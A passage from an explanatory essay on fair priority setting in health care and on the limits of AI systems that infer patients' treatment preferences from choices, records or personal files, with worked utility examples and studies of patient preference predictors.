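2. Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs fairly.
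3. Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers revise it if the challenge is good.
4. Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

*What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* explains that publicity requires leaders to take their decisions and reasons to every section of the public, rather than only answer questions. Courts can help enforce the four conditions. Syrett compares these conditions with judges' own idea of fairness in cases about national appraisal agencies, and treats fair procedure as separate from the outcome. A judge can therefore find that an agency acted unfairly without ruling on whether a drug is worth its price.

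The decision-makers develop reasons as they face real cases, so they do not have to settle all their principles in advance. Daniels considers this the best prospect of eventual agreement. Practical details can determine whether it works. Daniels discusses a study of two committees that decided on new technologies, in which the cardiac committee's single lay member was less effective than the cancer committee's three.

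For treatment recommendations, this approach suggests that a public body should decide which treatments to fund, perhaps by comparing their cost per QALY with a threshold, and the program should rank the funded treatments by the patient's values alone. If the body has turned down a drug that would suit her, the program should tell her so and explain how to appeal. If the program instead included the drug's cost in her personal score, the drug would also move down the list, but she would mistake a public decision for advice about her own good. Hospitals can allocate beds in the same way. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* applies the conditions to intensive care, where an admission rule may determine whether a patient can have surgery at all.

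### Relatives who bear the burden

A funding committee can do little about burdens that fall within one family. John Hardwig's essay *What About the Family?* (1990) began a long philosophical dispute about them. It argued that when a treatment will greatly affect relatives' lives, their interests deserve weight alongside the patient's, and that the patient's do not automatically take priority. His *Is There a Duty to Die?* (1997) described a woman of 87 with heart failure who kept choosing aggressive treatment. She lived for nearly two more years, and the daughter who looked after her lost all her savings, her home, her job and her career because of the illness.

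Critics replied that sick people are easily pressured, and that a doctor who weighs the family's interests can no longer promise to act for the patient. In 1993, Jeffrey Blustein argued that families should take part in the discussion but that competent patients should keep the final decision.

Many patients take their relatives' burdens into account themselves. Suppose a father in the surgery case gives dependent survival a utility of 0.7 when he thinks only of his own life. Medical care scores 0.725 and surgery 0.67. When he also considers what his son would have to do, he lowers the utility to 0.55, and surgery scores higher, at about 0.66 compared with 0.61 for medical care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would call the first figure a *welfare preference*, which concerns only a person's own good, and the second an *all-things-considered preference*. An interviewer may get either one, depending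 on how she words the question. If the decision belongs to the father, the second should count, since it includes everything he cares about. A system that also added the son's burden separately would count it twice.

This does not help the daughter in Hardwig's example, whose mother gave too little weight to the daughter's losses. Rules made in advance could protect her without giving her a vote on the treatment. A hospital could require that nobody assume a relative will provide care. Staff would ask the relative privately, and if she declined, they would describe dependent survival to the patient as life in a nursing home or with paid carers. The father might then value that life at 0.4 instead of 0.7 and choose surgery after all. The rule would change the outcomes available to him but still let him decide how to weigh them. It would not help relatives who feel unable to say no.

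### Doctors who refuse

Doctors have duties of their own, so a patient's preference for a treatment does not oblige them to provide it. *What is clinical medicine* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes doctor and patient as deliberating as equals about their shared goal of benefiting patients who need care. A surgeon with that goal can decline to perform an operation that would only do harm. Similarly, in a 2005 English case brought by Leslie Burke, the Court of Appeal held that a patient can't demand a treatment that the doctor considers contrary to the patient's clinical needs.

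Doctors often justify refusing a treatment by calling it futile, but the word can hide a value judgement. A doctor who calls a 1% chance of survival futile means that the chance isn't worth the suffering, but the patient may disagree. In 2015 the American Thoracic Society and four other professional bodies advised intensive care doctors to use "futile" only for treatments that cannot achieve their physical aim. When a treatment might work but doctors think it would be wrong to give it, they recommended a process that includes a second opinion, review by a hospital committee, an attempt to find another hospital and a chance to appeal to an outside body.

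A treatment recommender could make the same distinction. It could leave out an operation that cannot work, but it should list a disputed one with the doctors' objection, so the patient knows there is something to appeal.

### What procedures need to know

Supporters of preference learning can point out that all these procedures depend on information about what people want. NICE's value set, for example, comes from interviews with the public. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* describes Ontario's programme to reduce waiting times, in which expert panels tried to use justifiable reasons but no members of the public took part in the decisions. Nobody could tell whether the public would have chosen the same reasons or applied them in the same way. A system that learned the preferences of thousands of people might have provided some of this information.

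Supporters of fair procedures could accept help from a system that models people's preferences, but they would not let its results settle the matter. Suppose its results showed that 70% of taxpayers would put smokers last in the queue for lung treatment. A committee would still have to ask whether fair-minded people, including smokers, could accept that as a reason for doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a similar worry about averaging the judgements of people who rate AI systems. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on the average will discriminate. They suggest that it may sometimes be better to give extra weight, or even a veto, to the people most affected.

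A patient can appeal against a committee's decision by arguing that it relied on a trial that excluded people of her age. She would find it much harder to contest a figure that a model had estimated from a million choices, unless the model's builders could give reasons for it.

Fair procedures can also leave a committee without a decisive reason for its choice. Fair-minded members may agree that total benefit and priority for the worst off both matter, and still have to choose between the one very ill patient and the ten others. If they vote, the losing side has grounds to accept the result as legitimate, but the vote does not show that the result was right.

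### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target even when only one person's interests are at stake. A preference only ranks two options and leaves out the person's reasons. One patient may refuse a feeding tube because she hates tubes, and another because she wants to die at home. A program given only their refusals cannot predict how either would feel about a drip a nurse could set up in her bedroom.

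Preferences also change. If a patient changes her mind because she has learned something, a program can aim at what she would want when fully informed. But people adapt to disability or neglect, and then their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. Russell warns about machines that mould preferences, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that measuring only satisfaction would not distinguish such a machine from one that respects people.

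Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role. They point out that chatbot training already does this to some extent, since the people who rate answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it. Their ideal for a general assistant has four main features, and the right-hand column applies each one to treatment recommendations.

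| A good assistant | A treatment recommender might |
|---|---|
| does not presume to know what someone wants | ask about dependent survival instead of guessing from the patient's age |
| accepts that some choices are hard | explain both treatments without naming a winner |
| respects people's values and lets them change without manipulation | offer a meeting with people who live with dependence, but not press the patient to accept it |
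| respects other people | refuse to help a patient deceive the relative who would care for him |

The people affected, such as patients, doctors and insurers, would negotiate these standards. They would need to agree only on rules for one kind of system, not on a scale for ranking every outcome. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect such rules to be much easier to agree on, and note that a system needs less information to follow a limited set of rules than to infer everybody's preferences.

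The negotiators might still fail to agree. One answer in the paper is that a system could follow the rules people *would* agree to, but someone has to estimate those rules by predicting what the stakeholders want and would concede. A second answer is that people who disagree can each use their own system when doing so has little effect on others. That would help less in medicine, where patients share beds, staff and money.

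Even if a recommender follows standards for its role, such as respecting the patient's values, it must still learn something about u to judge whether surgery suits her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and treat learning what a user prefers as a separate task from learning how to help. They also accept ordinary reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Choosing between a tablet and an injection may be such a task. Their disagreement with Russell is therefore about what counts as success. He wants the machine to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, while they want it to use preferences as evidence of what a person values.

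### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Every method described so far that calculates with u assumes that there is a u to find. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, doubts this on the basis of work by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Her *small-improvement argument* can be put in terms of the surgery case:

1. A patient finds surgery neither better nor worse than medical care.
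2. She finds surgery with a private room better than surgery with a bed on a shared ward.
3. She still does not find surgery with a private room better than medical care.
4. If surgery and medical care had been equally good, the private room would have made surgery better.

So the two treatments are not equally good either. Chang says such options are *on a par*. They are comparable, but no single scale measures both. Utilities cannot represent parity, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

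A patient who hesitates between treatments may not know enough about them yet. Chang answers this objection with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters. Someone who has tried both knows exactly how they taste to her, yet adding whipped cream to the pie may still not settle her choice. This reply works for desserts, but a patient cannot sample dependent survival before she decides, so her hesitation may still come from ignorance. The argument makes it plausible that options can be on a par, but it doesn't show how often this is true of treatments.

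Goodman uses parity to argue against Russell's proposal that machines learn people's values from their choices. Chang thinks that people facing a hard choice can create a reason by committing themselves to one option. A patient might resolve to stake everything on full recovery, which gives her a reason to have surgery that she did not have before. If Chang is right, a program could not have discovered that reason in advance, however closely it observed her. It would also wrongly infer from her choice that her u had been below 0.615 all along. Goodman concludes that machines cannot resolve such choices and should not try.

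### Modelling a gap in the ranking

Preference-learners can use a range of utilities for a patient instead of a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list such intervals among several ways to represent incomplete rankings. Suppose the patient who gave dependent survival 0.5 in one interview and 0.75 in the other has no settled view between those values. Surgery is ahead by 0.075 at 0.5 and behind by 0.0875 at 0.75. A program that recommends a treatment only if it is ahead across the whole range would recommend neither treatment.

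This model also reproduces the small-improvement argument. If a private room adds 0.02 to the score for surgery, surgery is still behind by 0.0675 at the upper end, so the program still recommends neither. The improvement would have to add more than 0.0875 to settle the choice. Goodman's claim that AI cannot work without a single number for each option is therefore too strong.

But the interval only records that the patient has no ranking, and someone still has to choose a treatment. A designer could tell the program to use the midpoint, 0.625, which favours medical care by about 0.006. The designer would then be making the patient's decision for her, by assigning her a complete ranking that she does not have.

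The program could instead leave the choice to her, but it would first have to recognise that there is a gap in her preferences. An ordinary prior that spreads u from 0.5 to 0.75 covers the same range, but it means that she has a definite utility which more questions would reveal. A program with that prior might keep asking until she gave an answer just to end the conversation, and then treat that answer as her settled preference. Her hesitation alone would not show whether she had a gap or a definite utility that was still unknown. Staff could arrange for her to talk to people who live with dependence and then ask her again. If she still favoured neither treatment, and a small improvement to one of them made no difference, more questions about u would probably waste her time.

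## Whether preferences can be inferred from choices and records

A patient in the surgery case refuses the operation. She may have a u of 0.9 and understand the odds, in which case medical care scores 0.875 for her and surgery only 0.69. Or she may have a u of 0.3 and be wrong about the odds. If she believes that surgery brings a 0.30 chance of recovery, a 0.10 chance of dependence and a 0.60 chance of death, she would score it at 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.33. Medical care scores 0.425, so she turns down the treatment that would suit her better.

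The patient with a u of 0.9 needs nothing more, but somebody should tell the other patient that the risk of death is half what she thinks it is. A program that assumed refusals reflected only preferences would record a high u for both. It would keep recommending medical care to the misinformed patient, which is worse for her than surgery by 0.205.

Observing more patients does not help separate preferences from misinformation. Suppose 60% of a hospital's patients refuse the operation. This could be because half of all patients have a u of 0.9 and a fifth of the others are misinformed. It could also be because only 20% have a u of 0.9 and half of the others are misinformed, or because nobody has a u of 0.9 and 60% are misinformed. Records of another 10,000 patients would make the estimate of 60% more precise without favouring any of these explanations.

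### Any preference can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general this problem is. They describe a person using two unknowns, a reward function R (what the person wants) and a *planner* p (everything that leads from wants to actions, including false beliefs, bad habits and impatience). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

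For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants. For the refusal, this allows some sensible explanations and some strange ones:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Dependent survival is worth 0.9 to her | Knows the odds and picks the better option |
| Dependent survival is worth 0.3 to her | Picks the better option, using false odds |
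| Dependent survival is worth 0.55 to her | Knows the odds but is cautious, with r(p) = p² |
| Anything at all | Refuses every operation |
| Death above dependence, and dependence above recovery | Knows the odds and always picks the option she likes less |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists normally would, doesn't rule out the strange ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could state it. "She refuses every operation" needs only a very short program, because it leaves out what she wants, whereas a realistic account of her values and mistakes needs a much longer one. An explanation in which the patient picks what she likes less is about as simple as one in which she chooses sensibly, and it predicts the same behaviour if her preferences are also reversed.

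These results about simplicity are partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. But the basic theorem doesn't rely on simplicity. More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows how the person would act in every situation. Most other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. For example, doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged.

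Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must supply assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make when choosing, because observation cannot supply these. They also point out that people often judge each other irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share such assumptions. Hospital staff therefore have some assumptions to start from, and any nurse would dismiss the last two rows of the table. The first three are harder to choose between, because doctors meet patients of all three kinds, and each kind needs a different response.

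### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Programs that infer preferences therefore rely on a *behavioural model*, an assumed link between what people want and what they do. An assistance game needs one too. A common choice is the Boltzmann model, in which people pick the better option more often when it is better by a wider margin. In the surgery case it gives

P(surgery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

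where the gap is the expected utility of surgery minus that of medical care, and β is how consistently the person chooses. At β = 0 the person is tossing a coin.

Suppose a patient answers the surgery question many times, worded differently each time. Her u is 0.3, so the gap is 0.205, and with a β of 10 she picks surgery 89% of the time. A program that assumes a β of 5 needs a gap of 0.41 to explain the same choices, so it infers a u slightly below 0. It still correctly recommends surgery. But if she later faces a riskier operation that is worth having only if u is below 0.15, the program will wrongly recommend that too, because her u is actually 0.3.

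A mistake about her beliefs does more damage. If the same patient thinks surgery kills 60% of people, she picks it only 28% of the time. A program that has the right β but assumes her beliefs are correct infers a u of 0.76 and recommends medical care.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the exact conditions under which an error in the usual behavioural models leads to faulty conclusions about preferences. They consider an error-free model unrealistic, so the practical question is whether a mostly accurate model gives mostly accurate preferences. Many standard models assume that people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have evidence against both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models can cause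 large errors in the inferred preferences, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

Repeated mistakes are especially misleading to a program that expects random ones. Suppose patients who want to walk again miss 30% of their morning physiotherapy sessions, and those who don't care miss 90%. If the program treats each absence as independent, one absence triples the odds that a patient doesn't care, and five in a row multiply them by 243. But if her painkillers wear off before the session every morning, the fifth absence adds almost no information to the first.

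### Stating assumptions and asking questions

Researchers can write their assumptions about people's errors into the program, where critics can examine them. The correction for distorted probabilities discussed earlier does this for answers to the standard gamble. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues did it for impatience by inferring people's preferences and planning biases together. Researchers can also have the program learn the behavioural model from data, but Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried this in 2019.

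The other reply is to combine observation with questions. A nurse could ask the patient who refused surgery how many people in 100 she thinks die from it. If she answers 60, the nurse can tell her the number is 30 and offer the operation again. If she accepts, her u is probably below 0.615.

This question takes little effort compared with the benefit it can bring. If half of all patients have a u of 0.9 and a fifth of the rest are misinformed, one in six of those who refuse is making a mistake. Finding and correcting these mistakes gains an average of 0.034 per refusal. If only 20% have a u of 0.9 and half of the rest are misinformed, the gain is 0.137. A program can use the question without first determining which case is true.

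Answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers them too. A patient who still refuses may be cautious about risk, or may not believe the nurse. The observer must also assume that the patient understands the question and answers sincerely, though deliberate misreporting is a separate problem. But staff can partly check her understanding by asking her to explain the odds in her own words, which a program cannot do if it has only her refusal.

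### Beliefs, descriptions and changes of mind

False beliefs about treatment are common enough to matter when inferring preferences. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, used a national survey of older adults in Switzerland. Only 9.3% of respondents correctly estimated a 70-year-old's chance of leaving hospital alive after cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) performed outside hospital. Most (65.2%) said they would want CPR if their heart stopped, and those who overestimated survival were more likely to want it.

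Some of these people would presumably change their minds if they knew the true figure, just as fewer heart patients wanted surgery after using a decision aid in the Toronto trial. The survey alone can't show how many, because hopefulness may lead people both to guess high and to want CPR, in which case correcting the guess would change few minds.

The wording of accurate information can change people's choices. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients with other conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better survival after five years, but some patients die from the operation. Some people read that 90 patients in 100 live through surgery, and others read that 10 in 100 die. In one comparison, 18% of those given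 the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those given the death figures. The wording also affected the doctors' choices.

When a patient's answer depends on which of two descriptions is used, the program has no mistaken belief to correct, because neither description is truer than the other. A program could describe the choice both ways and rely only on answers that stay the same. Patients whose answers change may have no settled preference, like the patient with a range of utilities from 0.5 to 0.75.

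Preferences can also change with time and illness. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing care from others as equal to or worse than death. Taken literally, that rating means a u of 0 or less. Some of them might rate it differently after living that way for a year. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, who found that most patients keep the same end-of-life care preferences over time and through changes in health, but about 30% do not.

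If 30% of patients reversed a yes-or-no choice, a perfect record of their earlier choices would match their current preferences only 70% of the time. The 30% mismatch counts as error only if the program is meant to predict current preferences. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* distinguishes what a patient prefers about a future condition from what the person in that condition will prefer. A program could estimate both, but someone else has to decide which one to follow in choosing treatment.

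### What treatment records reveal

Hospitals have far more records of treatments than of conversations about values, so designers may want to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the treatment records. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing in intensive care units*, did this with a large American database. They concluded that doctors seemed to pay more attention to keeping heart rate and breathing stable than to measures of oxygen. This may be a useful finding about doctors, but it doesn't show what the patients cared about.

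Even doctors who care only about what patients want work under constraints. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in the surgery case, half with a u of 0.3 and half with 0.9. The doctors know each patient's u and try to act on it, but the operating theatre has time for only 20 operations, so the records show 20 operations and 80 courses of medical care. Fitting a Boltzmann model with a β of 10 to these records, assuming the doctors could have chosen either treatment for everyone, gives a single u of 0.83, when the true average is 0.6. If the hospital then opened a second theatre, the program would recommend against using it.

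*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) calls this kind of error choice set misspecification, meaning that the program is wrong about which options were available. According to Skalse and Abate, the consequences can be catastrophic. In the theatre example, the error is easy to fix if the hospital also recorded when the theatre was full, because the program could then learn only from days with a free slot. Hospitals are less likely to record that an insurer refused to pay or that a daughter couldn't take time off work.

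Evidence suggests that medical records often don't match patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the orders in the medical record agreed with what patients had said they wanted only 30.2% of the time. A program that learned to reproduce those orders perfectly would also reproduce their mismatch with patients' stated wishes.

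A whole group's choices can also have two explanations. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to both historical mistrust and cultural differences. A program trained on those orders would predict that a Black patient is more likely to want CPR. It couldn't distinguish patients who want CPR from those who fear that a hospital will neglect them if they sign an order, although reassurance might change the decision only for those who fear neglect.

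### Relatives as predictors

A quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make their own decisions when key choices arise, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). A *surrogate*, usually a relative, then decides for the patient. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate therefore has to infer the patient's preferences, as the programs above try to do, but cannot ask the patient.

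Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what they would want in imaginary medical situations, and asked surrogates to predict the answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. Agreement ranged from roughly 58% to 70% depending on the situation, according to *Accuracy of surrogate decision making; Physicians' willingness to limit life-sustaining care* (2006), a summary on the palliative care blog Pallimed.

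*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That conflicts with the 68% figure if chance means a coin toss, but a coin toss may be the wrong comparison. If 65% of people want CPR, as in the Swiss survey, someone who answers yes for every patient is right 65% of the time without knowing anything about them.

In the surgery case, suppose relatives acting as surrogates choose the wrong treatment for 32% of patients of each kind. The average score is then about 0.69, compared with 0.66 if everyone has surgery and 0.7525 if informed patients choose for themselves. Letting relatives choose therefore gives about a third of the improvement over surgery for everyone that letting informed patients choose would give.

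### From demographic to personal predictors

Researchers began to ask whether statistical models could predict what patients would want as well as relatives could. The idea of a *patient preference predictor* goes back to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), and Annette Rid and David Wendler turned it into a formal proposal in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, religion and education to estimate what an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

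Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for predictions of a patient's preferences. A prediction could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could also set a weak default, which doctors follow unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values.

The proposed predictor could match a relative who is right 68% of the time even though Schneider and colleagues found earlier that demographic characteristics explain little of the variation in people's preferences. When most people want the same thing, predicting the majority view comes close to that accuracy. But a predictor that does this will be wrong about nearly everyone in the minority, who have the most to gain from an individual prediction.

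Critics objected that statistics about similar people reveal nothing about the patient's own reasons. In response, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, in 2024. Developers would further train a language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Relatives could then ask the resulting "digital psychological twin" what the patient would want. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reported that the group was working on a prototype but had not yet completed and formally tested one.

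### Tests of predictors so far

The closest thing to a working predictor uses survey data and conventional machine learning. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. One used demographic data, another used data likely to be in hospital records, and the third added information about personal preferences. All three were better than participants' partners at predicting whether participants would want CPR.

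Tests of language models have mostly used invented patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each invented patient made a series of choices between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's choices and predicted 20 more. In a 2026 conference poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the group reported a similar test with 605 invented patients who were deciding which donor kidney to accept.

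*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. It tested whether language models, given 20 decisions by one respondent, could predict that respondent's other decisions.

| Predictor | Choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, in Shalowitz and colleagues' review | Treatment in imaginary situations | 68% |
| Machine learning, in Starke and colleagues | Wanting CPR | Up to 70.6% |
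| GPT-4 with 28 earlier choices | Cancer treatment | 70.5% |
| GPT-4 with one earlier choice | Which kidney to accept | 75.5% |
| GPT-4 with five earlier choices | Which kidney to accept | 80.0% |
| Small neural network with 20 earlier choices | Who should receive a kidney | 82.4% |

The table omits the language models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* because the examples barely improved their predictions. The small neural network learned from the same 20 decisions, so those decisions contained useful information. Similarly, Bose and colleagues found that their small statistical model learned users' preferences better than a large language model did.

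These percentages are a poor basis for ranking the predictors because the tasks were not equally difficult. Starke and colleagues and Meier and colleagues both used Swiss participants in the same survey programme. If about 65% of the 1,811 participants wanted CPR, predicting yes for everyone would have been nearly as accurate as the best model. In the surgery case, going from 68% to 70.6% adds only 0.005 to the average score. The CPR model may also have learned a preference that depends on a false belief, since so few of Meier and colleagues' respondents knew how often CPR works.

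The invented patients in the kidney test also make the task easier because their choices were generated from a statistical formula for how people weigh one feature against another, so GPT-4 had to recover a formula from examples. No invented patient misunderstood the odds, reacted to the wording or changed their mind after an illness. In the cancer test, Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 53% with five earlier choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Few incapacitated patients will have left even ten comparable choices. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models might do better.

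There is also evidence that simulated people are too similar to one another. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared real people's answers to a survey about trust in health care with answers from language models playing individual people. The models' answers clustered near the middle of the scale and showed much less distrust. On two questions, the average simulated answer differed from the average human answer by about 1.4 standard deviations. A predictor with this fault would be inaccurate for patients who distrust hospitals and want less treatment than most.

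Earp and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which language models with access to long interviews predicted people's attitudes and values with an accuracy of about 85%. But the original paper, by Park and colleagues, reports that the models reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models would be right 68% of the time. That would still be impressive for predictions across many topics, but it is no higher than relatives' average accuracy.

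### Is a correct guess enough?

Many critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on a distinction by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, contrast predictions with *advance directives*, documents in which people say how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. Signing one is an act of choice, much like refusing a ventilator in person, whereas a prediction that somebody would refuse is only evidence about them. Stated wishes therefore come before presumed ones, and doctors turn to the patient's best interests only when nobody can establish either.

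Earp and colleagues accept this order, so they differ from Funer and Hempeler mainly on where to put effort. Funer and Hempeler want more investment in digital tools that help people write directives. But many people never write one, and directives are often too vague for the decision at hand. Ballantyne and Style suggest that the predictor draft a directive while the patient is still well, for the patient to correct and approve. Earp and colleagues welcome this suggestion, and it might satisfy both sides. If the patient reads the draft carefully, the approved directive would record the patient's own decision rather than a prediction of it.

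Another objection is that a predictor doesn't understand the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather wants treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that a language model can produce reasons for relatives to assess. In their hypothetical example, the reason is a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive after a stroke if he could not communicate. Relatives can check that such an email exists and decide how seriously he meant it, but they can't easily check whether it led the model to its prediction.

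Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using a model trained on a patient's files to predict their treatment preferences. If the files contain statements that bear on the decision, relatives and doctors should read them, with the date and context. Training loses these details, so the model may give an old joke as much weight as a considered wish. If the files contain nothing relevant, the model relies on what people in general tend to say but writes in the patient's style, which makes the guess look more personal than it is. Marchegiani proposes a *patient preference retriever*, which would search the files and show relevant passages word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

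This argument is strong when the files contain a clear statement or nothing at all, but often they will contain several weak hints. Suppose a program starts with a 50% probability that u is high and finds three independent remarks, each twice as likely to come from someone with a high u as from someone with a low u. The three remarks raise the probability to 89%. The retriever would show all three and leave relatives to combine them. Shalowitz and colleagues' review gives some reason to doubt that relatives do this well, since surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient predicted the patient's preferences no better than those who had not. But those relatives were relying on memory, and seeing the patient's exact words might help more.

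### Objections to the data

Sharadin points out that a language model's prediction can change with the wording of the request, since politeness and word choice often affect a model's answers. Earp and colleagues reply that people are also sensitive to framing, and that developers can test different wordings and combine the results. Combining the results makes the output more stable, but if the patient's own answer would also have depended on the wording, a stable output would hide this from the relatives.

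Critics also doubt that online behaviour reveals what people want from medicine, because people post the version of themselves they would like others to see. Earp and colleagues point out that patients may also do this in formal planning conversations, for instance by emphasising family and religion over personal freedom. They would let people choose in advance which material a predictor may use, and would rely on questionnaires or interviews where possible. To protect privacy, they suggest running the model on a local computer so that people don't have to send personal files to a company.

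These measures protect people who plan ahead, but those people could write a directive instead. A predictor is most useful for patients who made no plans and have no relatives. Someone else would have to consent to the use of these patients' private messages, or the program would have to use only public posts and hospital records.

Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor that is only as accurate as relatives could still work faster, relieve relatives of some of the strain and make predictions for patients who have no relatives. They are replying to some critics who think a predictor should be much more accurate than relatives to justify its costs and risks. Earp and colleagues' argument seems right for a tool that informs a discussion. A hospital that used a predictor to overrule a relative would need better evidence, including evidence from cases in which relatives and the predictor disagreed.

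### How to find out whether inference works

An unconscious patient can't say whether a model has predicted their preferences correctly. An October 2025 article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, reported that no hospital had yet deployed an AI surrogate. It described plans by a researcher named Ahmad to test models on patient data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. Ahmad acknowledged that he could check a prediction only if the patient survived and could later say whether it was right. Survivors are a biased sample. If most patients who would have declined treatment die without it, a model that always predicts "yes" will look more accurate than it is.

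Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including, where possible, people who are about to lose capacity. Shortly before that happens, researchers could record what these patients want. They could then predict those answers using only earlier data, and ask the patients again after they recover. The test should include people who want less treatment than most, and it should compare the predictor with relatives, a simple statistical model and giving everyone the majority answer. Asking the same questions twice, a few weeks apart, would show how accurate any predictor could be.

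A doctor needs to know which predictions to trust, and average accuracy does not show that. In the kidney test, GPT-4's stated confidence averaged between 75.6 and about 79 out of 100, close to its actual accuracy. It would be more useful to know whether it made most of its mistakes when its stated confidence was lowest. If so, doctors could use the high-confidence predictions and leave the other cases to relatives.

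Researchers could test the kind of inference needed for the patient who refused surgery. A program would observe the decisions of a group of patients and predict which of those who refused would change their minds after learning the true odds. Staff would check what each patient believed, correct any mistakes and offer the operation again. If the program correctly predicted who then accepted, it would have distinguished false beliefs from a high u. If it did not, it should leave refusals unexplained and prompt someone to ask the patients why they refused.

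## Whether the preferences of several stakeholders can be combined

A system that inferred everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to recommend a single treatment. Suppose the patient in the surgery case is a widower with a grown-up daughter. He has a third option, comfort care at home, which would not treat the disease but would relieve his symptoms for the few weeks he has left.

The patient gives dependent survival a utility of 0.3, so surgery scores 0.63 for him and medical care 0.425. Comfort care scores about 0.12. His daughter dreads losing him in the operating theatre. She would prefer medical care or, failing that, for him to spend his last weeks at home. The payer, an insurer or a public health service, would spend most on medical care, because it often leads to years of paid help, and least on comfort care. In the table, each stakeholder's scores run from 0 for the worst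 of the three options to 1 for the best.

| | Surgery | Medical care | Comfort care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Payer | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Total with the payer's scores halved | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total with the patient's scores doubled | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

With equal weights, comfort care has the highest total, although it is the patient's last choice. Halving the payer's scores puts medical care first, and doubling the patient's puts surgery first. The recommendation changes each time even though the three stakeholders' preferences stay the same.

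### A model with several unknown utility functions

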